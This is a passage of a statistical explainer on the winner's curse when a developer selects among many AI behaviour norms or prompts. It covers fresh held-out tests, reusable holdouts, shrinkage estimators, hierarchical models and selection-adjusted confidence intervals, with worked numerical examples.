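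Even the paired margin of error includes zero, so 400 situations are too few to confirm a real improvement of this size. With 1,600 situations, the margin falls to 2.0. Good candidates can be hard to separate. Blum and Hardt took the ten leading entries on the public leaderboard of a photo-rating competition and used paired tests to compare the first with each of the others on 8,400 fresh photos. After correcting for the nine comparisons, they found that the first entry differed significantly from only two of the others.

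If the developer has already measured the current norm's pass rate on tens of thousands of earlier situations, it could compare the winner's fresh score with that rate instead. The margin of error would be 3.6, slightly smaller than the 3.9 from pairing. In this example, pairing is more precise only when the norms disagree on less than about 14% of situations. Pairing is still usually safer, because the earlier requests may have been easier or harder than the fresh ones.

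### Splitting the same stock repeatedly

The score from a single split depends on which situations happen to land in which half, and averaging over many splits reduces this effect of chance. The developer scores every candidate on every situation, divides the situations at random into two halves, picks the winner on one half and records its score on the other. The developer then repeats the division and selection with new random halves and averages the recorded scores. Each new split reuses the original results, so it requires no further runs of the AI.

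The average describes the procedure of choosing a norm on half the situations, and the winner can differ from split to split. With 800 situations, this average would be about 83.5%. The norm that wins on all 800 would average 84.1%, so the estimate is slightly too low for the norm the developer finally adopts.

Adding more splits soon stops helping much because they all reuse the same situations. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* reports a simulation with 500 items and ten candidates in which going from one split to five narrowed the confidence interval by 22%, and going from five to ten narrowed it by only another 4%.

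Repeated splitting also works only if nobody used these situations to write the candidates. The constitution merged rule by rule from two others, for example, would still average its inflated 85% on random halves of the 400 situations used to merge it, so splitting would not expose the inflation. The developer would have to redo the merge for each split, using only one half of the situations. For an automatic search, this means rerunning the whole search each time. The paper did this for one model on one subject, which took 20 complete searches.

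### SIREN and the score it is compared with

SIREN, the method proposed in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, applies repeated splitting after a search has finished. It takes a frozen shortlist of prompts and a set of items that the search did not use. In each of ten splits, it scores the shortlist on half of the items, turns the scores into weights, and calculates the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. The weight of prompt $k$, with score $s_k$ between 0 and 1, is

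$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

a formula called the softmax. The temperature $\tau$ determines how strongly the weights favour the best prompt.

The researchers tested SIREN on the Math and Law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with eleven language models and two search programs (random search and DSPy). They compared it with the common practice of reporting the best prompt's score on all the items. On average, the best prompt's score was above the reference value in every combination:

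| Questions | Search program | Prompts on the shortlist | Best score minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Random search | 10 | 3.1 points |
| Math | DSPy | 6 | 1.4 points |
| Law | Random search | 10 | 1.9 points |
| Law | DSPy | 6 | 1.0 points |

These figures are measured against the value of the weighted mix, and at the temperature of 1 used in the experiments the weights are almost equal, so even an accurate score for the best prompt can look like an overstatement. Suppose one prompt is right 40% of the time and nine others 30%, and luck doesn't affect their scores. The best prompt gets a weight of 10.9% and each of the others 9.9%, so the mix is worth 31.1%. An accurate report of 40% for the best prompt would count as 8.9 points too high.

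The sizes of the gaps also suggest that some reflect real differences. A score on the 1,251 Math questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If ten prompts were equally good and had independent errors, luck would put the best one about 1.9 points above the average, well short of the 3.1-point gap. If half the error variance is shared, only about 0.6 of the 3.1 points is due to luck, according to the formula for the overstatement. For Law with DSPy, however, luck could account for the whole gap of 1.0.

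An appendix to the paper compares each method's estimate with a target that matches the method's own rule, so the best prompt's score is compared with the value of picking the best prompt. By this measure, across 176 combinations of model, subject, search program and search budget, the best score was only 0.22 points too high on average. Its average absolute error was also 0.22, about the same as SIREN's 0.24. Each method was right in 165 of the 176 combinations about whether the search had improved on the default prompt. The average error was 1.28 points for a single split and 0.56 for ten splits with the best prompt chosen in each.

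The 0.22 figure is probably too low, though. To calculate it, the researchers redrew items at random from those they already had and treated each prompt's average over the full set as its true value, so they didn't count luck in the full set as error. The real overstatement is likely between 0.2 and about 1 point.

In the paper's simulations with equally good candidates and 500 items, the curse made the top score 1.5 points too high with three candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50. SIREN uses smooth weights because a tiny change in the data can change the winner when two candidates are nearly tied, and ordinary confidence intervals miss this source of error. Intervals meant to be right 95% of the time were right as little as 89.8% of the time when each split picked a single winner, but at least 93.7% of the time with smooth weights. However, those simulations used a temperature of 0.1,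 which favours the best candidate more than a temperature of 1 does. A developer who will adopt one norm should estimate the value of that norm, but SIREN at a temperature of 1 estimates something close to the average of the shortlist.

### Using a held-out set more than once

A strict rule of one test per held-out set is expensive for a developer who revises a norm every month. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a "reusable holdout", in which a program controls all access to the held-out set. Adapted to norms, it works like this:

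1. The developer submits a norm, and the program calculates its scores on the evaluation set and the held-out set.
2. The program checks whether the two scores differ by more than a threshold, to which it has added random noise.
3. If they don't, it returns the evaluation-set score, which the developer already had.
4. If they do, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, and subtracts one from a budget. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

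The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that hardly depend on any one person's data. With the noise added, the answers reveal very little about any single situation, so the developer can't fit a norm to the situations in the test. Testing a norm uses none of the budget when its two scores agree, so the developer can test a great many such norms.

Dwork and colleagues tried this on random data, in which no attribute could predict the label. They generated 10,000 examples for the search and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them to predict the label. Measured on the ordinary held-out set, the predictions were over 63% accurate, although their true accuracy was 50%. With the reusable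 holdout, the analyst's predictions showed essentially no overfitting to the held-out examples.

For a developer with a few hundred situations, the method is less useful. With the experiment's threshold of 4 points, the program would often return the inflated 87.1% in the running example, because the winner's two scores would differ by 3.6 points on average. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but use up the budget sooner. The published bound also requires about 14 million situations to guarantee errors below 10 points with 95% confidence for 100 norms and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues explain that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment added much less noise than the proof calls for.

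#### Yes-or-no answers

Often the developer only needs to know whether a norm passed. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a mechanism that gives only yes-or-no answers, as do Dwork and colleagues. In their proof, they count the possible sequences of answers, because a developer who could have received only a few sequences can't have learned much.

A developer with a small held-out set can use it to test several norms by asking only whether each new norm beats the current one by a set margin, and stopping at the first yes. Every answer before that is a no, so the held-out set can affect when the developer stops but not which norm comes next. The ordinary correction for several tests is therefore enough. To keep the total risk of a false yes at 5% over up to five tests, each test should have a risk of 1%. With 400 situations and 16% disagreement, this raises the required lead from about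 3.3 points to 4.7. The developer still needs a separate fresh set to measure the score it reports, because a norm that has just passed a threshold has probably had some luck.

#### The Ladder

The Ladder, which publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the best so far, gives somewhat more information. Blum and Hardt's version that needs no tuning requires a margin of one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the new entry and the best so far. With 400 situations and disagreement on 16% of them, a new norm would have to beat the best so far by about 2 points.

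Scores can't rise by a clear margin very often, so even in the worst case the error grows with the logarithm of the number of entries instead of the square root. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 entries from the photo-rating competition through the Ladder, and the order of the top ten changed only slightly, so honest competitors would have lost little.

The published scores still contain the ordinary optimizer's curse. Under an attack designed to exploit the Ladder, the final score was about as inflated as the best score from the same number of random entries. The proof also requires tens of thousands of situations to guarantee an error below 10 points for 100 norms. With a few hundred situations, the Ladder is a sensible way to limit how much information about the test set leaks during a search, but the developer should keep a separate set of situations for the final score.

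### How a fresh test goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably to keep searching on the held-out set. Suppose the winning norm passes 334 of 400 held-out situations, and the developer reads the 66 failures and adds exceptions that fix 20 of them. The score on the same set rises to 88.5%, but if the exceptions are so narrow that they rarely apply to anything else, the true pass rate is still about 83.5%. One sign of this problem is that the score on the old held-out set keeps rising while the score on a new sample stays level. Once anyone has read the failures, the set has become part of the search data, and the next test needs a new one. A dated log of every access makes it easy to check whether a set has already been used this way.

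Testing several finalists and reporting the best score repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. With five equally good finalists at 83.5% and 400 held-out situations, the best score would be about 2.2 points too high if the errors were independent, or 1.5 if half the error variance were shared. Readers can spot the problem when more than one norm has a held-out score. Choosing among finalists this way is fine, since it uses more data, but the chosen norm then needs another fresh test. Comparisons between teams are also biased when one team tries more versions. In one simulation in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, a system with 50 versions to choose from outscored an equally good one with three versions 94% of the time.

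Near-duplicates are harder to notice. People send the same request twice, and a program that generates test cases may fill in the same template a hundred times, so a random split puts copies on both sides. If half the held-out situations have a close copy in the evaluation set, and the winner's luck came from the situations rather than from the AI's randomness, about half of the 3.5-point overstatement remains in the held-out score, which would be about 85.3% instead of 83.5%. The developer can check for this by scoring the held-out situations with close copies separately from the others. Preventing it is better, by grouping related situations before the split and keeping each group on one side. For the robot constitutions, that would mean splitting by scene.

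### When the AI judge repeats its error

A fresh test removes luck in the choice of situations, but it can't remove a consistent error in the scoring method. Many developers use a language model as the judge. Suppose this judge gives higher marks to answers that include reasoning and an alternative, whether or not these help the user. A norm that requires both will score equally well on the evaluation set and the held-out set.

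Searching over many norms makes this worse because it favours the ones the judge overrates. Suppose the judge's error varies from norm to norm with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the spread in quality and the measurement error in the running example, and that the three are independent. The top score among 100 candidates then averages 88.7%, which is 8.7 points above the mean. On average, quality, measurement error and the judge's error each account for one third of that lead. A fresh test with the same judge gives 85.8% on average, while the true value averages 82.9%. Using 10,000 fresh situations would narrow the interval around the test result but would not remove the judge's error.

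*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) analyses the same problem in another field. Researchers often train a model on past data to predict the outcomes of different decisions, such as which city to send a refugee to. They choose the decisions with the best predicted outcomes, then use predictions again to estimate the benefit. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported the benefits of such decisions, 53 evaluated them this way.

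Papers that defended the practice usually gave one of four reasons: the model was accurate and stable, the past decisions had been random, the type of model was flexible enough to fit the truth, or the models for choosing and for evaluating were trained on separate halves of the data. Bastani and colleagues prove that the estimated benefit can be arbitrarily far above the true benefit even when all four are true. A model can be accurate on average over past decisions and still be wrong about the unusual decisions that an optimizer picks. A second model trained on fresh data can make the same mistakes because it has the same structure.

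Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee placement in a world where no policy could do better than random assignment. The standard method reported employment gains of around 60%, comparable to the 22% to 75% in published studies. The simulation doesn't show that the real gains were zero. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the groups behind those studies estimated its gains again without relying on a predictive model, and still found a benefit.

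An AI judge can also pass several reassuring checks and still overrate the winner. It may agree with people on 95% of ordinary answers, give nearly the same marks when run again, and agree with a second judge from the same model family. The winner's score may also hold up on fresh situations. None of these checks compares the judge's marks with people's marks on the winner's own answers.

The researchers placing refugees can't observe what would have happened in another city, but a developer choosing a norm can have the AI answer the held-out situations under the winning norm and have people grade the answers. The graders should see answers from the winner and the current norm in random order, without knowing which is which. If the judge's marks exceed the graders' by more for the winner than for the current norm, the search has probably selected for the judge's errors.

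Measuring the judge's average error on the winner takes a fair number of human grades. If the judge and the graders disagree on 10% of the winner's answers, 400 graded answers measure that error with a margin of about 3.1 points, and 1,600 with a margin of 1.5. Using the judge can still save some human grading. The developer can have it mark 10,000 fresh answers, have people grade a random 400 of them, and correct the judge's average by the average difference on those 400. With 10% disagreement, the corrected score has a margin of 3.2 points, only slightly smaller than the 3.6 from the human grades alone. With 4% disagreement, the margin is 2.1.

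## Shrinking the winner's score toward the group

A fresh test needs situations that the search hasn't used, and a developer may have none left. Shrinkage corrects the winner's score using only the scores the developer already has. It moves every score toward the group average, moving noisy scores the most. The result depends on what the developer assumes about the group, and most of the difficulty is in choosing those assumptions.

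### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Take one norm from the running example, before the developer has looked at its score. All the developer knows is that it comes from a group whose true past values average 80%, with a spread of 2 points. This starting belief is the prior. The likelihood gives the probability of each possible score for a given true past value, here a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, which is what the developer should believe after seeing the score. When the prior and the likelihood are bell curves, the posterior is one too, and its mean is

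$$\mathbb{E}[v_k \mid \hat v_k] = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\hat v_k - m).$$

The fraction is the part of the norm's lead over the group that the developer should keep. With a spread and a measurement error of 2 points each, it is one half, so the winner's 87.1% becomes about 83.5%. With 1,600 situations per norm the fraction would be 0.8, and with 100 it would be 0.2. The posterior's standard deviation is

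$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2e^2}{s^2+e^2}} = 1.4 \text{ points},$$

so the winner's true past value lies between 80.8% and 86.3% with 95% probability.

Smith and Winkler proposed this remedy in *The optimizer's curse* and described it as "disciplined skepticism". If a norm were scored on many possible evaluation sets, its raw scores would average out to its true value. But the developer knows only the score, and so needs an estimate that is right on average over all the norms that might have got that score. Most norms that score 87% in such a search are good norms that were also lucky and have a true value below 87%, because norms that are truly at 87% are very rare.

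### Estimating the spread from the candidates

The developer doesn't know the spread, but can estimate it from the scores. Measurement error adds to their variance, so subtracting it leaves an estimate of the variance of the true values:

$$\hat s^2 = \operatorname{Var}(\hat v_1,\dots,\hat v_K) - e^2.$$

In the running example, the scores have a variance of about 8. Subtracting the noise variance leaves $8-4=4$, so the true values have a spread of 2 points. With 100 candidates, the observed variance is typically off by about 1.1 in either direction. The fraction is then between 0.42 and 0.56, and the winner's estimate is between 83% and 84%, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

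Shrinking a score toward the group is harder when the group is small. A commenter on the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* made up a game with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a label that gives the exact number of coins, 50. Each of the other nine labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and these labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine boxes hold 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than the box marked 50 holds.

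We can use the formula to find this out without opening a box. The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves 5 for real differences, so the fraction to keep is 5/71.5, or about 0.07. The label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, below 50. But the margin is small, and nine boxes are too few to rely on.

Subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores sometimes gives zero or a negative number. With ten norms and a true spread of 2 points, this happens in about one search in eight. Such a result suggests that the scores can't distinguish the norms, so it is better to calculate the largest spread consistent with the data than to assume that the norms are equally good and use the group average as the winner's estimate. Suppose ten norms average 80%, the best scores 83%, and the variance of the scores is 3.6, less than the 4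 expected from error alone. The 95% upper limit for the spread is then about 2.4 points, and the winner's estimate is between 80.0% and 81.8%, depending on which spread is right. A developer with records of earlier searches over similar norms can use the spread found in those searches.

### When 87% beats 90%

Shrinkage can change the order of the candidates when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one norm from the group in the running example passes 90% of 100 situations and another passes 87% of 1,600. If the developer calculates each measurement error from the norm's own score, the errors are 3.0 and 0.84 points. The first norm keeps 31% of its lead over the group average and the second keeps 85%, which gives estimates of 83.1% and 86.0%.

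The 83.1% estimate is still slightly too high. Pass rates near 100% have smaller errors, so a score raised by luck appears more precise than it is. Recalculating the errors from the shrunken estimates, and repeating until the estimates stop changing, gives 82.1% and 85.9%. The second norm then has about a 97% chance of being truly better. The same refinement would raise the winner's estimate in the running example from 83.5% to 83.8%.

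Ranking by shrunken scores does not always help. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) simulated a search across 50 American urban areas for the neighbourhoods where poor children go on to earn the most. Choosing by raw estimates led to slightly better neighbourhoods than choosing by shrunken ones, perhaps because the bell curve fitted many of the urban areas badly.

### James and Stein, Tweedie's formula and hierarchical models

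Shrinkage has a justification that doesn't depend on a prior. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, proved that when someone estimates three or more averages at once, a form of shrinkage has a smaller expected total squared error than the raw figures, whatever the true averages are. The version that shrinks toward the group average needs at least four, and multiplies each lead by

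$$1 - \frac{(K-3)\,e^2}{\sum_k (\hat v_k - \bar v)^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average score. For 100 norms this gives 0.51, almost the same as before. For the nine boxes it gives 0.30, which puts the box marked 60 at 52 coins and makes it the wrong choice again. The guarantee covers the total error over the group. It doesn't promise a better estimate for the winner in particular.

Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a more flexible correction, which Robbins first reported in 1956. It reads

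$$\mathbb{E}[v_k \mid \hat v_k] = \hat v_k + e^2\,\frac{d}{d\hat v}\ln f(\hat v_k),$$

where $f$ is the density of the scores, in effect a smoothed histogram. If many more candidates scored just below 87% than just above it, a norm with 87% is more likely to be a lucky one from below than an unlucky one from above, so the formula lowers its score. If $f$ is a bell curve, the result is the same as the posterior mean above. But $f$ can have any shape, and the developer can estimate it from the scores without ever estimating the prior. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, a set of lecture notes, describes how Efron fits a smooth curve to the histogram, in a simulation with 1,000 scores at a time. A hundred norms give a much rougher curve, especially at the top, where there are only a few scores and the developer needs the slope most.

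Hierarchical models extend the same idea to data with several levels. Gelman mentions in *The optimizer's curse* that his 2007 paper with Rogard and Lu independently reached a Bayesian analysis similar to Smith and Winkler's. Smith and Winkler analyze one choice among many options, while the 2007 paper covers many choices between two options each and averages the results. The constitution merged rule by rule from two others fits the second case, since picking the luckier rule on each of 20 topics raised an 80% pass rate to an apparent 85%. Shrinking the difference between the two rules' scores on each topic toward the average difference would remove most of those 5 points, because the differences vary about as much as they would by luck alone. Shrinking the finished constitution's score as a whole wouldn't do this, since the developer scored only two constitutions.

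For AI evaluations, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, provide a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute. They designed it for nested data, such as repeated answers to questions within subjects, and for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. A simple model of this kind for norms would be

$$\ln\frac{p_{kj}}{1-p_{kj}} = \alpha + a_k + b_j, \qquad a_k \sim N(0,\sigma_a^2),\quad b_j \sim N(0,\sigma_b^2),$$

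where $p_{kj}$ is the chance that the AI passes situation $j$ under norm $k$. The model estimates the norms' quality ($a_k$) and the situations' easiness ($b_j$) together, and never predicts a pass rate above 100%. The developer has to choose priors for $\alpha$, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, and check that the fitting procedure has converged. In return, the model averages over all the plausible values of the spread, so a search with ten norms doesn't end in an estimate of exactly zero.

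*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods on a test of AI agents and found that hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. Hierarchical models are still rare in AI evaluation. The toolkit in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses conventional confidence intervals, though the paper acknowledges that Bayesian methods are more principled for small studies and that people tend to misread conventional intervals as Bayesian ones.

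### Does the posterior need a further correction for selection?

The formula treats the winner like any other norm, although the developer is looking at it only because it won. The statistician A. P. Dawid argued in 1994 that this is correct, because a posterior already takes all the data into account, including the scores that determine which norm won. As Andrews and colleagues write it, the posterior given the scores and the winner's identity equals the posterior given the scores alone.

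García Rasines's notes describe the difficulty with this argument. Suppose the developer claims to know nothing about the norms and uses a flat prior, which treats all true values as equally likely. The posterior mean is then the raw score, 87.1%, with the usual margin of error. Everyone agrees that this estimate is wrong after selection, and calling it Bayesian doesn't correct it. If the likelihood is correct, the prior must be wrong. A flat prior implies that norms differ so much that luck could hardly decide which one wins, so it isn't neutral here. The choice of prior therefore matters more for a winner than for a norm picked in advance.

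Even with the right prior, the estimate is right only on average over the group. A norm with a true past value of 85% gets an average estimate of 82.5%, while a below-average norm tends to be overestimated. This is acceptable to a developer who repeatedly chooses from such groups, but less so to someone who cares about one particular norm.

Dawid's argument also fails if the developer hides some of the data. Suppose a developer keeps testing a single norm on fresh batches of 400 situations until it passes at least 84% of a batch, then reports only that batch's score, 84.5%. The ordinary formula gives an estimate of about 82%. The correct likelihood is the probability of that score given that the developer reports only scores of 84% or more, and it gives an estimate just under 80%. Yekutieli (2012) explains that the ordinary posterior is right when each candidate has its own true value and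 the developer picks among the candidates, but needs a correction when the developer filters measurements of one true value.

### Which group does a norm belong to?

Efron calls this the question of "relevance", and it can change the answer by several points. Suppose experts wrote a few of the norms, their norms average 84%, and one of them scores 85%. Shrinking that score halfway toward 80%, the average of all candidates, gives 82.5%, while shrinking it halfway toward the experts' average gives 84.5%. Both calculations are defensible, but a developer who decides after seeing the scores will be tempted to choose the higher result, so the developer should include each norm's origin in the model before scoring. Luettgau and colleagues suggest treating model families as a level in the hierarchy, and a developer can do the same with norms from the same source.

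Bad candidates can also distort the estimate, as disastrous rewrites did for Hu and Tang. If the developer adds ten nonsense norms that score about 60% to the 100 in the running example, the group average falls to 78.2%, but the variance of the scores rises from 8 to about 41. Nearly all of that variance looks like real differences between norms, so the winner keeps 90% of its lead over the average, and its estimate rises from 83.5% to 86.2% even though the winner hasn't changed. Controls such as "No Rules" in the robot study and drafts that failed for an obvious reason therefore don't belong in the group.

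Near-copies of a norm can make its score look more reliable than it is. Suppose the winner is one of ten small edits of the same norm, the ten average 86.5%, and any two of them disagree on only 4% of situations. A developer who treated the ten as a group of their own might take their close agreement as confirmation and would estimate the winner at about 86.5%. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the ten scores share nearly all their luck. The correct calculation shrinks the winner's score toward the average of its family of edits, then shrinks that average toward the average of all families, which gives about 83.4%.

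### Real outliers and shared errors

A bell curve has thin tails, so the formula treats a very high score as mostly luck. Suppose instead that most norms are mediocre and a few are far better. The true values of past norms start at 78% and thin out exponentially above that, with the same mean of 80% and spread of 2 points as before. For a norm that scores 90%, the bell-curve formula estimates a true value of 85%, which is 3 points too low. Tweedie's formula gives 88%, because with an exponential tail it subtracts the same 2 points from every high score.

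Andrews and colleagues measured how much a wrongly shaped prior matters in their simulated neighbourhoods. Shrinkage with a bell-curve prior typically gave the smallest errors of the methods they compared, but its 95% intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time in some urban areas and just over 80% in the best. These intervals were for averages over a third of an area's neighbourhoods, so they were very narrow and even a small bias could make them miss the true value. The interval for a single norm is wider relative to its likely bias and should contain the true value more often, but the estimate still deserves more trust than its margin of error.

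Shrinkage can't remove an error common to all the scores, because that error also moves the group average. If half the error variance in the running example is shared, the top score averages 86.1%. The correct estimate, which uses only the candidate-specific error in the formula, is 84.1%, while using the full error would give 82.1%. The correct estimate has a standard deviation of 1.8 points rather than 1.4, because it still contains the shared error.

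Shrinkage does not correct an AI judge's errors in favour of particular norms, because those errors look like real differences in quality. In the earlier example, where such errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score averages 88.7% and the true value averages 82.9%. Shrinkage gives 85.8%, the same as a fresh test with the same judge, so agreement between the two methods is not evidence that the judge is right.

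### Intervals that need no prior

Some statisticians prefer to correct the winner's interval without assuming anything about the distribution of true values. Andrews and colleagues developed two such intervals and compared them with an older one using the results of JOBSTART, a trial of job training for school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. The programme had little effect at 12 sites. At the thirteenth, in San Jose, participants earned $6,547 more over two years than the control group. Researchers later tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 new sites and measured an average loss of $1,135.

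The older one, the *projection* interval, is wide enough to cover all the candidates' true values at once with 95% probability, so it covers the winner's too. It stays valid if the developer then passes over the winner and adopts, say, the second-best norm because it is shorter. The *conditional* interval accounts for the fact that the winner's score had to beat the runner-up's, and contains the true values that would make a lead of this size unsurprising. It is right 95% of the time even among only the searches that particular candidate wins. The *hybrid* interval starts from a very wide projection interval and applies the conditional method inside it. It is right in at least 95% of all searches, but this rate is not guaranteed among the searches a particular candidate wins.

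These methods hardly changed the San Jose result because the site was so far ahead of the others. The usual interval was $3,615 to $9,479, and the hybrid interval was $3,420 to $9,538. Shrinkage would have changed the result a great deal. Applying the formula to the published estimates, whose standard errors Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct, gives a spread of about $1,160 between sites and an estimate of about $2,950 for San Jose. But the other 12 sites show no spread beyond measurement error, so a bell curve describes the group poorly. The San Jose programme also did well in a separate trial, which suggests that it was a real outlier and that $2,950 is too low. Even $2,950 is about 2.5 standard errors above the result at the new sites, so the winner's curse alone probably can't explain the disappointing result there.

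In a search over norms the leaders are usually close together, and these methods cost much more. The table applies them to a typical search in the running example, with a runner-up at 86.1%, independent errors and a measurement error of 2 points for every norm:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring selection | 87.1% | 83.2% to 91.0% | 7.8 |
| Shrinkage, if the prior is right | 83.5% | 80.8% to 86.3% | 5.5 |
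| Hybrid | 85.0% | 79.1% to 90.8% | 11.7 |
| Projection | 87.1% | 80.1% to 94.1% | 13.9 |
| Conditional | 85.0% | 72.1% to 90.7% | 18.6 |

The conditional estimate is also unstable. If the runner-up had scored 86.85%, one situation behind the winner, the conditional estimate would fall from 85% to about 76%, below the average norm. One would expect a tiny lead if both scores were extreme luck, and the method uses no information about the group that could rule this out. The hybrid estimate would fall to 79.5%. Andrews and colleagues found similar differences in interval width for their neighbourhoods. The usual intervals averaged 1.1 percentile points, the hybrid ones 3.6 and the conditional ones 21.5.

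They recommend the hybrid interval unless there is a specific reason to need the conditional guarantee, such as a developer publishing results only when its own norm wins. Readers then see a filtered set of searches, so a guarantee that holds on average over all searches doesn't help them. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) also stresses that such guarantees imply nothing about the cases in which a particular candidate won.

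#### Dropping the candidates that had no chance

A projection interval is widened to account for every candidate, including those with almost no chance of winning. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) avoids this with a "zoom correction" that accounts mainly for the candidates close enough to have won. The correction works when scores depend on one another in unknown ways, as they do when every norm is tested on the same situations, and it doesn't require normally distributed errors.

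The simplest version of the procedure starts with the margin that covers all $K$ candidates, which is 7.0 points for 100 norms. If the lowest-scoring candidate trails the winner by more than four times that margin, the procedure drops it, incurs a very small penalty and recalculates the margin for the remaining candidates. It repeats this until the lowest remaining candidate is within four times the current margin of the winner. This sets the lower end of the interval, and a similar procedure sets the upper end.

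In the running example, a norm would have to be 28 points behind to drop out. None is, so the interval is as wide as the projection interval. If 95 of the norms had scored around 50%, the margin would fall to about 5.2 points. The method therefore helps most when a search produces many failures and a few good norms, which is also when a bell-curve prior fits worst.

The zoom correction can also list the candidates that might truly be the best. On Chatbot Arena data from 2024, it reduced the list of models that might have the highest win rate from nine to six, at 90% confidence. For the 100 norms, the list at 95% confidence would include every norm scoring above about 73%, which is nearly all of them. The developer can't say which norm is best, although the winner is probably a good one.

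Studies disagree about which interval is narrowest. In every setting simulated in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), hybrid intervals were narrower on average than those from an earlier method by Zrnic and Fithian. Zrnic and Fithian found hybrid intervals about as wide as those from their newer method, but wider when there were many candidates. Berman and colleagues found hybrid intervals too cautious in simulated A/B tests. Zrnic and Fithian propose using the zoom correction as the first step of the hybrid method. This should do better than the ordinary hybrid, but they hadn't tested it.

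### Shrinkage or a fresh test?

If its assumptions hold, shrinkage gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 1.4 points without any new test situations. A fresh test would need about 690 situations to match that, or about 400 if half the error is shared. For a developer with few situations and a large group of norms written before any scoring, shrinkage probably gives the best estimate available. Splitting the existing data instead can lead to a worse choice. For the job-training trial, Andrews and colleagues calculated that using half of the data to choose a site and half to test it would reduce the expected benefit of the chosen site by over 26%.

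A fresh test is better when the search used earlier scores to write new candidates, since shrinkage and these intervals both take the final list of candidates as given. It is also better when there are only a few norms, when the winner scores far above the rest, or when the developer has to convince people who don't share the developer's prior.

A developer who can both shrink the winner's score and test the winner on fresh situations should use the posterior from the search as the prior for the fresh test. Suppose the shrunken estimate is 83.5% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the winner then scores 81.5% on 400 fresh situations, with a measurement error of 1.9 points. Weighting each figure by one over its variance gives 82.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The developer should still publish the fresh score separately, since it is the only one of these figures that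 doesn't depend on the prior.

Before averaging the shrunken score with the fresh score, the developer should check that the two are compatible. If the model of the group is right, the fresh score should fall between about 79% and 88% in 95% of cases. A fresh score of 76% would suggest that something is wrong with the model, such as a badly chosen group or hidden reuse of the evaluation set. In that case, the developer should use the fresh score alone, because averaging would carry part of the error into the final estimate.

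## Working out what survives when situations change

Shrinkage and fresh tests both estimate the winning norm's true past value, 83.5% in the running example, but its pass rate in use can be quite different.

### Three parts of the shortfall

Write $m$ for the candidates' average true past value, as before, and $m_d$ for their average deployment value. The gap between the winner's selection score and its deployment value is then

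$$\hat v_w - d_w = \underbrace{(\hat v_w - v_w)}_{\text{overstatement}} + \underbrace{(m - m_d)}_{\text{common fall}} + \underbrace{\big[(v_w - m) - (d_w - m_d)\big]}_{\text{lost advantage}}.$$

The common fall is the drop in the average candidate's pass rate, which can happen when users start asking harder questions. The lost advantage is the part of the winner's true lead that was specific to past situations. A norm with detailed rules about tax returns might lead on an evaluation set collected in April and lose most of that lead by July. Either quantity can be negative.

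The drop in score that all candidate norms share when situations change matters for deciding whether to release the system at all, but not for choosing between the norms. That choice can change if the leading norm loses some of its advantage over the others.

How much of the lead lasts depends on how closely past and deployment values go together across candidates. Suppose the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, a spread of $s$ in the past and a spread of $s_d$ in use. The best prediction of a candidate's deployment value from its true past value is then a straight line, and its slope is the covariance, $\rho s s_d$, divided by $s^2$. Luck on the evaluation set doesn't carry over to use, so only the winner's true lead counts:

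$$\mathbb{E}[d_w] = m_d + \rho\,\frac{s_d}{s}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[v_w] - m\big).$$

With a slope of 1, the winner keeps all of its true lead. With a slope of 0, it does no better than the average candidate, and with a negative slope it does worse. The slope can also exceed 1, and on the rebuilt ImageNet test it was 1.1.

### The hundred norms in use

In the running example, suppose for illustration that the 100 norms average 76% in use instead of 80%, that their spread is still 2 points, and that the correlation is 0.5. The winner's true lead then shrinks from about 3.5 points to about 1.8, and its pass rate in use averages 77.8%.

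| Winner's pass rate | | Points lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| On the evaluation set | 87.1% | |
| On fresh past situations | 83.5% | 3.5 (overstatement) |
| In use, if it kept its whole lead | 79.5% | 4.0 (common fall) |
| In use | 77.8% | 1.8 (lost advantage) |

The winning norm scored 7.1 points above the average candidate. Half of that lead was luck and a quarter was specific to past situations, so only the remaining quarter carries over to new ones.

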